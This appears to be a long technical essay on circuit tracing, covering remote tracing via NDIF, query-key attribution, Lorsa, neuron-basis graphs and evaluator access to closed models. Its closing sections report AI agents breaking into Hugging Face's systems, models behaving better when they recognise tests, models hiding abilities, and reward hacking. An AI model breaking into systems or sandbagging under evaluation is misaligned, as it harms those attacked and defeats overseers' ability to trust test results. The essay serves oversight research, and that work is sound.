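They say that remote execution improves the runtime for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Their figures don't quite support this. NDIF took longer to run the experiment at every model size, usually by about half a second. Because its models were already loaded, it was faster from 1.3 billion parameters upwards if loading time is counted. But a researcher who loads a model once and works with it all day will hardly notice the loading time. The main benefit is that the researcher doesn't need the four H100s.

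The paper also compared NNsight with other software on the same machine, without NDIF. Activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B took 0.335 seconds with NNsight and 0.332 seconds with TransformerLens, the package that circuit-tracer uses by default, so NNsight is not inherently slow at reading and editing activations. If circuit-tracer runs more slowly with NNsight, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the backward passes or how the library manages memory. None of these tests timed a backward pass, so they are little help in estimating how long a whole graph would take on NDIF.

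### How much data has to travel

As with the 75-token prompt in the previous section, the amount of data depends mostly on whether the transcoders are on the server. If the researcher keeps them, the vectors that the server has to return for a 10-token prompt on Gemma 2 2B come to

$$26 \times 10 \times 2{,}304 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.2 \text{ MB per target}$$

With circuit-tracer's default maximum of 7,510 targets, the total is about 9 gigabytes, but a prompt this short would rarely have that many. At 100 active features per position, it would have 1,000 features and up to 10 logits to explain, so the total would be about 1.2 gigabytes.

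If the server computes the dot products itself, it can return only the edge weights. The 10-token prompt has 1,270 possible sources (1,000 features, 260 error terms and 10 embeddings). At four bytes per edge, the full matrix for 1,010 targets is about 5 megabytes.

Petals, another system for running large models remotely, illustrates how moving vectors back and forth slows an experiment. Petals can't carry out a user's edits on its servers, so it sends the residual stream to the user's computer, which changes it and sends it back. On a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at running a model normally, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment included edits. At that speed, the 1.2 gigabytes for the short prompt would take 20 seconds to arrive, and the 9 gigabytes would take two and a half minutes.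 A researcher could tolerate that wait for a single graph, but it would become tedious in a study of hundreds.

Returning only edge weights requires the transcoders to be on the server too. The larger CLT for Gemma 2 2B takes up about 167 gigabytes, which is too much to upload for one experiment. But a graph uses only the features that are active on its prompt. The researcher could first download the MLP inputs, which take up another 1.2 megabytes, and work out locally which features are active. They could then upload only the encoder and decoder vectors of those features. For 1,000 features, these vectors would take up about 9 megabytes with PLTs, or about 67 megabytes with a CLT whose active features are spread evenly over the layers. The server already has the true MLP outputs, so it could also calculate the error terms.

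This would suit researchers who have trained their own transcoders and don't want to publish them. For a popular model, it is simpler for the server to store one set of transcoders for everyone, as Neuronpedia does.

### Running circuit-tracer on NDIF

In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues wrote that they planned to let users run circuit-tracer on NDIF's servers "in the near future". This depends on the NNsight backend, which was then still experimental and slower than the default.

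The backend is now more widely used. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues announced that version 0.3.1 could trace any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library if the user briefly describes where the model's parts are, though the model still needs transcoders. Neuronpedia adopted the backend for Gemma 3 and also uses NNsight to run other models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

The connection to NDIF's servers seems not to have been built. Although NNsight's lead developer helped write the January announcement, it describes no way to trace on NDIF. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation for release 0.5.0 as it stood in May 2026, lists Neuronpedia, a Python script and a command-line program as the ways to use the library. It also warns that the NNsight backend, which it still calls experimental, may lack some functions. So researchers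 who want to trace on NDIF would probably have to write the backward passes themselves in NNsight, which is possible but much more work than calling a library.

### Whether this would work for a closed model

Neuronpedia performs attribution, pruning and steering for users who never handle the weights. NDIF runs experiments that its operators didn't design, on models far larger than any that Neuronpedia traces. Together, they leave little doubt that remote tracing is technically feasible. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt their approach without revealing model parameters, and encourage them to do so.

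However, NDIF would not currently protect those secrets. Users can read a copy of the model's parameters, which is harmless when anyone can download them. The meta version would also disclose the number and width of the layers, which Anthropic, for one, has not published for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The owner of a closed model would have to block access to the parameters, decide whether to disclose the layer dimensions, and consider what the activations might reveal.

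Neither service has had to find out whether any owner would agree to this, because the models they run are open. Neuronpedia does display graphs for one closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Anthropic chose the prompts, computed the graphs on its own systems and published the results. Visitors can explore these graphs but can't request new ones.

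## Explaining attention patterns as well: query-key tracing

Freezing the attention patterns removes every effect that a feature has on where the heads attend. In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph, this probably hid little more than the role of "National". On other prompts, the computation consists mostly of choosing where to attend. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the missing information makes many such graphs useless.

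One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the original graph, a strong edge runs from the "Sally" features on the earlier token straight to the output. This shows that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word rather than another. The graph also doesn't show which attention heads carried the information, because each edge sums the contributions of all heads and chains of heads.

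### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

To decide how much one position should take from an earlier one, a head multiplies the residual stream at the later position by a query matrix $W_Q$ and the stream at the earlier position by a key matrix $W_K$. The dot product of the two results is the attention score. Writing $x_q$ and $x_k$ for the two streams, and leaving out constant scaling:

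$$S = (W_Q x_q)^{\top}(W_K x_k) = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

A function called the softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern, whose weights add up to 1.

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either stream if the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to write each stream as a sum of features, a bias and an error. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ at the query position, feature $j$ has activation $a'_j$ at the key position, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their decoder vectors, then

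$$S = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a'_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Each term measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK (query-key) attributions.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose the stream at the second "Aunt" is $(2, 1)$, made up of an "after Aunt" feature with activation 2 along the first coordinate and a "name expected" feature with activation 1 along the second. At "Sally", the stream is $(3, 1)$, made up of "name of an aunt or uncle" with activation 3 and "first name" with activation 1. The matrix is

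$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 4, and it splits as follows:

| Query side | "name of an aunt or uncle" | "first name" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "after Aunt" | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| "name expected" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

If the only other position has a score of 1, the softmax gives "Sally" 95 percent of the attention. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature lowers the score for "Sally" to 0.7 and its share to 43 percent.

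But if the other position had a score of 6, "Sally" would get only 12 percent of the attention, even though its table would be the same. The method explains individual scores, but the attention pattern depends on how the scores at different positions compare. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they have to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend somewhere.

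If a model normalizes the residual stream before computing queries and keys, the researcher has to apply a linear version of that normalization to the feature vectors in the formula. In models with rotary position embeddings, the query and key transformations also depend on position, so a single $W_{QK}$ per head isn't enough.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

A head's scores are only useful to a researcher who knows which heads matter. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate "head loadings", the contribution of each head to an edge. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

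$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top}\, W_{OV,h}\, v_s\right) \alpha_h$$

where $W_{OV,h}$ is the head's OV matrix and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's.

This doesn't work well with transcoder graphs, where an edge can span many layers and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that even in GPT-2, attributing a graph's edges to heads and to pairs of positions took several hours. Training the model further until most attention weights were zero shortened this to minutes. The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90 percent of an edge. But the owner of a closed model would have to do the extra training, and researchers would then be studying a different model from the one customers use.

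Kamath and colleagues instead place features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. They tried training dictionaries on the attention layers, but errors built up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on SAEs for the residual stream at each layer. Their edges therefore pass through the real MLPs, so the measured connections may hold only for the prompt at hand, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

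### What the method found in Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end combined two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. In those heads, query-side "first name" features matched key-side features for a title before a name, so "Sally" attended to "Aunt" and picked up that information.

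To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where certain heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to edit roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, perhaps because later heads took over when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many edits.

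They also asked Haiku for the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The original graph showed only an edge from "B" to the answer. The new analysis found heads that tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing those features at B and adding them at another option supported this account. It remains unclear how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

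When Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow, they found that much the same "banana" and generic noun features contributed to the answer whether the question said "yellow" or "red", but different attention heads carried them. "Concordance heads" attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and "discordance heads" attended to it when the colour didn't. Surprisingly, they found no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with the colour in the question. Raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18+5=23.

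An ordinary attribution graph could not have revealed this mechanism. The edits make the explanation fairly convincing for these prompts, but the researchers chose the prompts and tested only one model. They also left out the effect of word order on attention, which probably matters when a text mentions several aunts. They named each head after what it did on the prompt being studied, but it may do other things elsewhere. That is one reason to look at heads across a wide range of text, as *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) sets out to do.

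*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for structure in the queries and keys themselves by splitting the query-key space into a few interpretable parts. A head gives a high score when a query and a key line up within one of these parts.

### Replacing attention as well as the MLPs

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, also replaces the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced the replacement it uses, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). One attention head may do several unrelated jobs, much as one neuron responds to several concepts, so Lorsa uses far more heads than the original layer and activates only a few of them for each token.

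Each Lorsa unit reads a single direction $w_v$ from earlier positions and writes a single direction $w_o$. With attention weights $\alpha_{ts}$ of its own, its activation at position $t$ is

$$z_t = \sum_{s} \alpha_{ts}\,(w_v \cdot x_s)$$

and it adds $z_t w_o$ to the predicted attention output. Training fits the sum of these contributions to the real layer's output, so Lorsa does for attention what a transcoder does for an MLP.

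A complete replacement model combines Lorsa units with transcoders. *Llamascopium*, the documentation for OpenMOSS's training software, dates the idea to February 2026 and the paper *Bridging the Attention Gap*, and describes the result as making the language model fully sparse. This describes the design but does not establish how closely the combined model follows the original. The errors Kamath and colleagues found when training dictionaries on attention layers are a reason to be cautious.

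Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B are of this kind. As Lin and colleagues describe them, the graphs show Lorsa units as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention, along with each feature's total over all its partners. These correspond to the cells and totals in the table above. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists about 16,000 units per layer, with 64 active at a time. If each unit has four vectors' worth of parameters, as in the original Lorsa design, the units across all 28 layers have about 3.8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself.

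### What the owner would have to add

Neither method needs new kinds of training data. SAEs on the residual stream need only one vector per layer for each token, half as much as transcoders. If the owner records the MLP inputs before normalization, that vector can be computed from the transcoder data, because adding an MLP's output to its recorded input gives the residual stream entering the next layer. Subtracting that stream from the next MLP's recorded input gives the attention output that Lorsa has to predict. But Lorsa units use activations from earlier positions, so they have to train on whole passages in order, not on activations shuffled token by token.

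A closed model would need its own SAEs, but researchers studying open models may not have to train any. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for attention and MLP outputs in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.

The demands differ more when it comes to tracing one prompt:

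| Task | Query-key attribution | Complete replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Record the run | Residual stream and attention patterns | Residual stream before each attention layer and each MLP |
| Split the scores | Each head's query and key matrices, or products computed with them | Lorsa's own query and key weights |
| Compute the edges | Backward passes through each layer, and OV products for each head | In principle, only the dictionaries and the recorded values |
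| Check the result | Edits to the query or key side of chosen heads | Edits to attention and MLP outputs |

The scores are easy to obtain. The logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights equals the difference between their scores, so an interface that returns attention patterns already reveals everything about the scores that affects attention. Splitting the scores into contributions from pairs of features is harder because it requires $W_{QK}$. An owner who wants to keep the matrix private could accept feature vectors and return only the product for each pair. With 100 active features at each of two positions, that is 10,000 numbers per head. But if researchers could submit any vectors they liked, they could eventually reconstruct the matrix from the returned products.

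Gradient and write access could replace the matrices. The researcher would set the query side of a head to one feature's vector and run a backward pass from the score to the key positions, which would give that feature's pairing with every key-side feature at once. Ordinary circuit tracing uses the same kind of access, but here it has to reach inside individual heads. The checks need similarly precise access, and the edited heads have to recompute their attention patterns, whereas the constrained patching described earlier holds all patterns fixed.

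A complete replacement model could reduce the access needed to compute a graph. Once Lorsa units and transcoders have replaced the attention and MLP layers, only residual connections and normalization lie between one feature and the next. The researcher can calculate the normalization denominators from the recorded residual stream and already has all the other weights, so read access should be enough. One way of initializing Lorsa needs more than read access, because *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) sets the initial values using the original heads' value and output matrices. The owner could run that step, but the resulting values would carry information about those matrices.

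Using Lorsa makes conclusions about the original model less certain. Lorsa's query and key weights explain where the Lorsa units attend, and *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* reports that these weights don't simply copy those of the original heads. A researcher with only read access could therefore produce an explanation of an attention pattern that looks complete, but be unable to test whether the original heads attend for the same reasons.

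## Graphs built from neurons instead of transcoder features

Training transcoders takes more compute than any other part of circuit tracing, and transcoders are the source of its error terms. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead use the model's own MLP neurons as the nodes of the graph, so there is nothing to train. Their experiments suggest that only a small share of neurons matters to any particular behaviour. Neurons are nearly always nonzero, which was one reason for training dictionaries, but an active neuron can have little effect on the output.

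### Altering the backward pass

Most current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. $\text{SiLU}(g)$ is $g \cdot \sigma(g)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one neuron, and the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ is what that neuron writes to the residual stream.

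Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the entries of the MLP's output as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the entries of $h$ instead were about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the nonlinearity acts on each entry of $h$ separately, which makes the model's concepts more likely to line up with those entries.

They leave the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, they freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators, as circuit tracing normally does, and also freeze $\sigma(g)$. A neuron's activation is then $s\,g\,u$, where $s$ is the frozen value and $g$ and $u$ are the two weighted sums. Because both sums depend on the input, the input times the gradient is twice the activation. For example, if $s = 1$, $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, the activation is 6, but the input times the gradient is $3 \times 2 + 3 \times 2 = 12$. Halving the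 gradient at this multiplication gives the correct total of 6.

With this altered pass, which follows a rule called RelP, the score of a neuron $v$ for an output $m$ is

$$\text{score}(v) = v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

If the researcher has a contrasting prompt, the change in $v$ between the two prompts replaces the first $v$. The pass continues through the MLPs, so one pass gives each neuron's total influence, including its effects through later neurons. To compute the edges, Arora and colleagues multiply a source neuron's activation by the derivative of the target neuron and stop the gradient at all MLPs in between, which leaves only direct effects, as in a transcoder graph.

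The graph needs no error terms because the neurons' outputs add up exactly to the MLP's output. However, it leaves out every neuron whose score falls below a threshold, and these neurons may matter collectively.

### Circuits for verbs and state capitals

The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues used four sentence patterns, ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences per pattern, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 more. They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also set the neurons inside the circuit to their average values to check that the preference disappeared.

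About 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at each token position, gave nearly perfect results on both measures. These circuits were about as small as those made from SAE features. Integrated Gradients, the older attribution method used for comparison, needed more neurons to do as well and took ten backward passes in this set-up instead of one. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar, but those tests used only Integrated Gradients.

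This is good evidence that neurons can compete with SAEs, but the test did not include transcoders, and verb agreement is a simple behaviour. The edges were also far less sparse than the nodes. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges to keep 80 percent of the preference, which is too many for a person to read.

To compare their method with CLTs, they repeated the Dallas example on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The graph had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

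So the model's neurons contain the intermediate step, but the researchers knew which groups to look for and chose the 23 neurons by hand. Some of the descriptions are also rather loose. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is labelled "words ending in 'un'".

### Grouping and labelling neurons automatically

Sorting hundreds of neurons by hand isn't practical for more than a few prompts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the sorting. For each neuron in a graph, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the top output logits. These two lists are the neuron's attribution profile.

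In Llama, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, so the nearby text that people usually rely on for labels is often not enough. Because the profile covers the whole prompt, it can pick up causes much further back.

ADAG puts two neurons in the same group if both their input lists and their output lists are similar. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is zero if either is zero. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with about 10 percent under a standard clustering method. The researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

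A language model then proposes 20 descriptions for each list, and another model tries to predict the list's values from each description. The correlation between predicted and true values is the description's score. On eight groups that people had made from the Dallas graph, the results were:

| | Expert's descriptions | Automatic descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
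| What the group does to the output | 0.65 | 0.81 |

This comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts according to the same score, and descriptions written by one language model may be easier for another to use.

Editing the groups is a better way to check the labels. On the Dallas prompt, setting the "capital city first token" group to zero changed the top answer from "Austin" (96.5 percent) to "Texas" (93.4 percent). Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Both results fit the labels, although editing most of the other groups hardly affected the answer.

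Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt in which an impatient user complains of "ridiculous" advice and mentions five leftover pills. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking all five. The researchers traced over 150 variants of the prompt, divided the neurons into 20 groups, and edited each group in turn. Without edits, 28 percent of the answers were harmful. Setting the activations of the "pills safety redirect" group to zero raised this to 88 percent. Doubling the activations of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90 percent, which helps explain why the prompt elicits harmful answers.

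But two of the five groups with reported results behaved contrary to their labels. Removing the "medication safety deflection" group eliminated harmful answers, and removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled their rate to 56 percent. A safety researcher who relied on the labels would have misjudged both groups, which is a strong reason to require write access even when the labelling is automatic.

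### How many transcoder features are really neurons

These results with neurons raise the question of what transcoders add. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski (one of circuit-tracer's developers) compare 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the models they imitate. The models come from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters.

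They treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. A strongly active gated neuron responds mainly to one direction in its input, which is the sum of its "up" and "gate" weight vectors if the activation is positive, and "up" minus "gate" if it is negative. Each unit therefore has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, like a transcoder feature. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if both its vectors closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

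In the second half of the models' layers, neuron features made up 4 to 31 percent of the dictionary but 14 to 59 percent of the features active on a typical token. The paper's headline figure, that neuron features are over half of the active features, holds for seven of the 13 transcoders. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up about 40 percent or more of the nodes in the last third of the layers. In the first third, they made up at most a third of the nodes.

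The neuron features seem to be the part of a transcoder that best follows the real MLP. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's derivatives had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone scored the same, while the other features alone scored about 0.05.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. If a feature reflects something real in the model, one would expect it to appear in both. In their main set-up, about 20,000 of 256,000 features did, and most of these were neuron features. But when they trained JumpReLU transcoders, the type Google uses, about 67,000 features appeared in both, and only 13,000 of these were neuron features. So there may be a good deal of stable structure that single neurons don't capture and the paper doesn't explain.

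In their last comparison, they replaced the model's MLPs altogether. Keeping only the strongest neurons in each layer gave worse predictions than transcoders did, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. Adding a linear map for each layer, trained to correct the output of the remaining neurons, kept the model's output probabilities closer to the original's than transcoders did, although the MLP outputs were still less accurate.

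I would not read too much into this win, because the map was trained partly to match the output probabilities, while transcoders usually learn only to match the MLP outputs. Training the map also took about 160 million tokens and required backward passes through the model. Neuron graphs don't need the map because they take their values from the original model.

### Where transcoders still do better

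Transcoder features are much better than neurons at representing specific, rare concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they picked the best unit in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B and checked whether the pair appeared in the text that activated the unit most strongly. It did for 75.6 percent of the pairs when the units were transcoder features and for practically none when they were neurons. This could be a serious disadvantage of neurons in safety work if the concepts of interest are similarly narrow.

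Neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features when they are only moderately active. In one test, a language model was given ten passages for each of two units and had to match another passage to the right unit. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings, whereas the transcoder had features specifically for red, each of which combined two to four neurons.

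A CLT also has the advantage of shorter paths, since a neuron graph needs at least one neuron for every layer that amplifies the same information. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that a CLT's cross-layer connections don't reflect the real computation, because in two open CLTs the features that wrote most to later layers resembled neurons least. They call this evidence preliminary. It is also inconclusive, because we would expect the same pattern if those features represented the combined work of several neurons.

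Neurons therefore seem most useful in later layers and for models that have no good transcoders. For early layers and narrow concepts, training transcoders still makes sense if the access and computing power are available.

### What access neuron graphs need

The two approaches make different demands on the owner of a closed model:

| Stage | Transcoder graph | Neuron graph |
|---|---|---|
| Training | MLP inputs and outputs for hundreds of millions of tokens or more | None |
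| Recording a prompt | MLP inputs and outputs, from which to calculate features and error terms | Neuron activations inside each MLP |
| Backward passes | Attention and normalization frozen, gradients stopped at the MLPs | The same for edges, plus the altered rule inside the MLPs |
| Labelling | Feature activations on a large body of text | Neuron activations on such text, or attribution profiles from the prompts under study |
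| Checking | Edits to MLP outputs, over a range of layers for a CLT | Edits to individual neurons |

Neuron graphs need no bulk export of activations and no large dictionaries on disk. They also remain usable when the developer updates the model, because there is no transcoder to go out of date, although somebody would have to recheck the labels. Neurons are also easier to edit than CLT features because each neuron writes at only one layer, which avoids double counting.

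Building these graphs takes little computation. The Dallas graph would need one backward pass to score the neurons and roughly 260 more to compute its edges, one for each neuron and output logit. Circuit-tracer's default limit allows 7,510 such passes. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 short addition prompts on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in about six hours on four GPUs, or around nine GPU-seconds per prompt.

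The owner would still have to build the altered backward pass into the service, and this pass involves more of the model's internals than the passes for transcoder graphs do. A researcher can supply a transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors, but a neuron's vectors are part of the model's weights, so the server has to do the calculations that involve them.

Releasing the neuron activations would also reveal more about the model. They show how many neurons each layer has, and a researcher who can also read the MLP outputs can work out $W_{\text{down}}$, which holds a third of the MLP's weights. The output is $W_{\text{down}}\,h$, so each token gives one linear equation for every row of the matrix. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so somewhat more than that many tokens of varied text would be enough to solve for the whole matrix. Write access would make this easier, because changing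 one neuron and reading the change in the MLP output gives that neuron's column directly.

The owner could avoid the most direct leak by keeping the activations on the server and returning only scores, edges and labels. When a researcher requests an edit, the server could return only the model's final output. The researcher could reproduce most of the Dallas experiment this way, but would have to trust the owner to calculate the graph correctly.

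## What outsiders can do with closed models in 2026

Ordinary customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can't carry out even the first stage of circuit tracing on their closed models. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that closed models can't support research into internal mechanisms, and they know of no closed model that gives users its internal states. A few safety organisations get more access than customers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that one of them, Goodfire, would analyse the internals of its models.

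### What the commercial interfaces return

Customers send a prompt and get text back. Some interfaces also return probabilities for the tokens in the output, but Michaelov and colleagues say this is far from universal. They know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early commercial models, that gave users the full probability distribution or the probability of any token the user chose. Charnock and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have given users some control over how the model samples tokens, and that customers can fine-tune some models, such as GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

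Outsiders can't train transcoders on a closed model's text, because transcoders learn from the inputs and outputs of each MLP. Even if Anthropic published the transcoders it trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a customer couldn't tell which features were active on a prompt, because the encoders need the MLP inputs from the model's run on that prompt.

Log-probabilities help only with measuring a model's output. A researcher who changed "Dallas" to "Oakland" in a prompt could see how far the log-probability of "Austin" fell, rather than only that the answer changed. But if the interface returns only the top few tokens, "Austin" may drop off the list. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can also reveal parts of a model's architecture, such as the width of its hidden layers, but knowing that width doesn't tell a researcher what the residual stream contains on a given prompt.

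Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but it doesn't give the customer direct write access. The customer only chooses the training examples, the provider adjusts the weights, and the resulting model still returns only text. The customer can't use it to suppress one feature on one prompt, which is necessary to check a graph, and the new weights may also change the model's behaviour on every other prompt.

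Even experiments that need only text are less reliable on a closed model. Providers update their models, sometimes without saying so, and withdraw old ones. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions. The text also comes from a product that may include a hidden system prompt, filters and web search, so a surprising answer may be caused by one of these rather than by the language model. An interface for tracing would have to bypass these components or show the researcher exactly which tokens reached the model.

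An outside company can offer features of a closed model only if the model's owner gives it access. Goodfire has sold an interface for reading and steering features, but the interface ran on open Llama models. By September 2026, when Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking*, the product on its website was Silico, which has versions for language models, life sciences and robotics.

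### Access levels and the EU's Code of Practice

Organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities usually negotiate their own terms with the developer. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for these evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. It does refer to three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level to match each of them:

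| Level | Access to the model | Standard in the Code | Use for circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, including the model's written reasoning, from versions with and without safeguards | Best practice | Varying the prompt |
| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning and the responses of safety filters | The state of the art | Measuring changes in the output more precisely |
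| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, logits and fine-tuning with a custom loss | More innovative | All four stages, if the evaluator has enough time and data |

Every step of circuit tracing except pruning requires AL3. AL3 also allows the edits used to check a graph, because it lets users change the model's internal states.

Charnock and colleagues are less clear about where read access belongs. Their general classification counts viewing activations as grey-box access, but their list for AL2, the grey-box level, omits it. A developer could therefore promise AL2 access and still withhold activations.

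On their reading, the Code wouldn't require a developer to release them either. They treat AL1 as the minimum and AL2 as the most that developers have offered so far. They say signatories "may" provide activations, for instance to reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities during a test. But they also say the Code is open to interpretation, so evaluators could argue for more.

AL3 doesn't specify how much text a researcher may run through the model or where a backward pass may start. An interface that returned only ordinary gradients of the output would arguably meet the definition, but it would give the wrong edges.

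Time could be an even bigger obstacle. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. At Ameisen and colleagues' estimate of 3,844 GPU-hours, training a CLT for Gemma 2 9B would take nearly four weeks on six H100s. The evaluator would use up almost the whole period before tracing any prompts. Training a CLT for a frontier model in the same time would require far more GPUs.

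Evaluators have often had much less time than this. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. To trace a model on that schedule, an evaluator would have to use transcoders the developer had already trained.

### What evaluators have received

Before the autumn of 2026, most of the outside access that developers publicly described was to text. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem.

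Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores. But these classifiers are filters around the model, and their scores don't show what happens inside it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

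Pressure for deeper access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. It also cites evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. If a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, its test outputs are poor evidence of what it would normally do, which is one of the best reasons for evaluators to want access to internals.

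In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies and give them access similar to an employee's. The details came over the next two months.

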